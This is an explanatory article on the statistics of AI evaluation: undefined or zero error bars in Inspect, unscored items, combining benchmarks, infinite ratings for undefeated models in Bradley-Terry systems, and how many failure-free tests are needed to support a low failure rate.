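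Inspect has several functions for error bars, but its reference page does not specify what *stderr* returns for one item. *bootstrap_stderr* resamples the scores, and every resample of one item is identical, so this method gives 0. *ci* multiplies the standard error by a value from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and that distribution is undefined for n = 1.

With two or more items, both frameworks can print a standard error of 0. A log on Hugging Face from December 2025 shows this in a development build of Inspect. Someone had run only the first two questions of a 4,321-question factual test, probably to check the setup. Llama 3.1 8B replied to both that it could not say, the judge marked both answers wrong, and the log recorded 0.0 for both accuracy and standard error. By the two-sided exact method, the model's true accuracy could be as high as 84%.

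UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, a guide for Inspect users, recommends the Wilson interval for pass rates, small samples and rates near 0 or 1. But most of Inspect's scorers report accuracy and the standard error by default, so users have to know to choose the Wilson interval instead.

Other libraries have treated identical scores as undefined. According to the tidyverse changelog for vitals, an evaluation package for R, its accuracy function was changed to return 0 instead of NaN when every score is 0. NaN was wrong there because a system that fails every test has an accuracy of 0. Coveralls (2025) lists a fix for a bug in the Unitxt library that produced NaN when scores were identical. NaN is an error for an average of identical scores, but for an error bar it would be less misleading than 0.

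The average of no scores is also undefined. Some of Inspect's metrics now return 0.0 for an empty list, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), but Inspect's *aggregate* function returns NaN if it has skipped every item. lm-evaluation-harness omits a metric from the results if it has no values.

The number of tests behind a rate can also be smaller than the number run. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that a run can fail through an API error or a broken container, and that a grader model can fail to return a score. Inspect leaves unscored items out of its averages. If 40 of 100 tests have no score and the other 60 show no failures, the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate is 4.9%, instead of the 3.0% it would be with all 100 scored. Inspect's logs record the number of scored and unscored items, so an evaluator can report the right denominator.

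### Combining several benchmarks

Leaderboards often combine scores from several benchmarks into one number, which small samples can make misleading or undefined. Some use a geometric mean, which is 0 if any score is 0. Suppose one model scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0 on three tests, and another scores 0.3 on all of them. Their geometric means are 0 and 0.3, so the second model ranks higher.

If the first model's zero is from only ten test items, it is weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would have an 11% chance of failing all ten. An evaluator can replace the zero with a small number, as trec_eval does, but the result then depends on the number chosen. The first model's geometric mean is 0.02 with 0.00001 and 0.19 with 0.01. The Bayesian estimate for 0 successes in ten, (0 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.083, gives 0.39 and puts the first model ahead.

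Other leaderboards rescale each score so that random guessing is 0 and human performance is 1:

(model − random) / (human − random)

Rescaling scores so that chance is 0 and human performance is 1 works poorly when people do hardly better than chance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 0.25. If people score 0.27 and a model scores 0.35, the model's rescaled score is 0.10/0.02 = 5. If the model's rescaled score is 0.5 on each of nine other tests, its average across all ten is 0.95, close to human level, because of this one test.

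The human score is an estimate. If it comes from 100 answers, its standard error is about 0.04, twice the gap in the denominator. A slightly different group of people might have scored 0.24, which would change the rescaled score from 5 to −10. If people score exactly 0.25, the rescaled score is infinite for most models and 0/0 for a model that also scores 0.25. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the raw score wherever the gap between the human score and chance is small compared with its standard error.

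A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it beats on each test, averaged over the tests. A single model has no others to beat, so its win rate is 0/0. If all the models tie on every test, each has a win rate of 0 when ties count as losses, 0.5 when they count as half a win, and 0/0 when the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving out ties can also exaggerate a tiny difference. If two models tie on 99 tests and one wins the hundredth, their win rates are 100% and 0%.

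### Ratings for an undefeated model

Some leaderboards rank chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Miller credits one of them, Chatbot Arena, with popularising confidence intervals for its Elo scores, a type of rating that comes from chess. The Bradley-Terry model, a common basis for such ratings, assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference d between their ratings. On the Elo scale, this chance is

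1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the ratings that make the observed results most probable. If A has beaten B in all ten comparisons, the probability of that record is the expression above raised to the tenth power. This probability keeps rising towards 1 as d grows, so no finite value of d maximises it and the estimate is infinite. The same happens when no model in one group has ever lost to a model in another group.

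Published ratings are finite because of a further assumption. One common approach, a form of regularisation, adds a few imaginary results to the record. The table shows A's lead over B under several assumptions.

| Assumption | A's lead after ten wins out of ten |
|---|---|
| No imaginary results | infinite |
| 0.1 of a win for each model | 802 |
| Half a win for each model | 529 |
| One win for each model | 417 |
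| Elo updates after each game, with a step size of 32 | 221 |

In the last row, both models start at the same rating and each game changes their ratings by a limited amount, so the lead is finite only because the games stopped. All five rows use the same ten results.

A bootstrap would not reveal the uncertainty, because every resample of ten wins is ten wins and the interval around 529 would have zero width. By the exact method, ten wins out of ten are consistent with a true win rate as low as 74%, which corresponds to a lead of 183 points. A leaderboard could therefore report a lead of at least 183 points, with no upper limit, instead of a single number.

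When a leaderboard has only one model, that model's rating is whatever starting value the organisers chose, because the results depend only on differences between ratings.

### Items that every model passes

If every model passes a test item, the item's scores are constant. Test designers often check an item by correlating its scores with the models' total scores, and here that correlation is 0/0. In statistical models that estimate item difficulty, the item's estimate goes to minus infinity, just as an undefeated model's rating goes to infinity.

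Items that every model passes do not change a ranking by average score, but they make models look more alike. Suppose all models pass the same 60 of 100 items, and two of them score 80% and 70% overall. On the other 40 items, those two score 50% and 25%.

Deleting the items that every model passes makes the differences between models clearer, but the scores then depend on which models are compared, since a weaker model might fail some of the deleted items. In a safety test, these items are also worth keeping because a future model could fail them. An evaluator can keep all the items and report how many distinguish between the models.

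### What a zero rate can support

The counts inferred earlier for the AI judges in the study by Do and colleagues include two zeros, one of which is much stronger evidence than the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught none of four rare violations. The one-sided upper limit on its catch rate is 53%, so it could catch about half of such violations and still have missed these four. All 24 of Gemini 3 Flash's flags for these violations were rejected, and the upper limit on the share of its flags that are correct is 12%. This is good evidence that most of its flags for these violations are wrong, although some of the 24 may come from the same run and so not be independent.

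A success rate of zero doesn't always need a confidence interval. In *Veritas*, the agent that did nothing failed all 72 tasks. It would fail them again because it always does the same thing, so its success rate on those tasks is exactly 0. An interval is needed only for a claim about other tasks. If the 72 were a random sample of such tasks, the interval for the share that a do-nothing agent would pass would extend from 0 to about 4%.

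To claim that a failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 independent tests without a failure. A claim of below 0.1% needs 2,995. If one test fails, the evaluator can still make the first claim, but needs 473 tests in total. The evaluator has to fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the results support the claim will make false claims too often.

The tests also have to be new to the system. If developers fix each failure and rerun the same 299 prompts until all of them pass, the final zero shows only that the fixes worked on those prompts. The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test, so it does not cover users who deliberately try to make the system fail.

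A useful way to state such a result is "The model gave 0 harmful answers to 299 independently written requests, none of which were used in development. The one-sided exact 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 1.0%."
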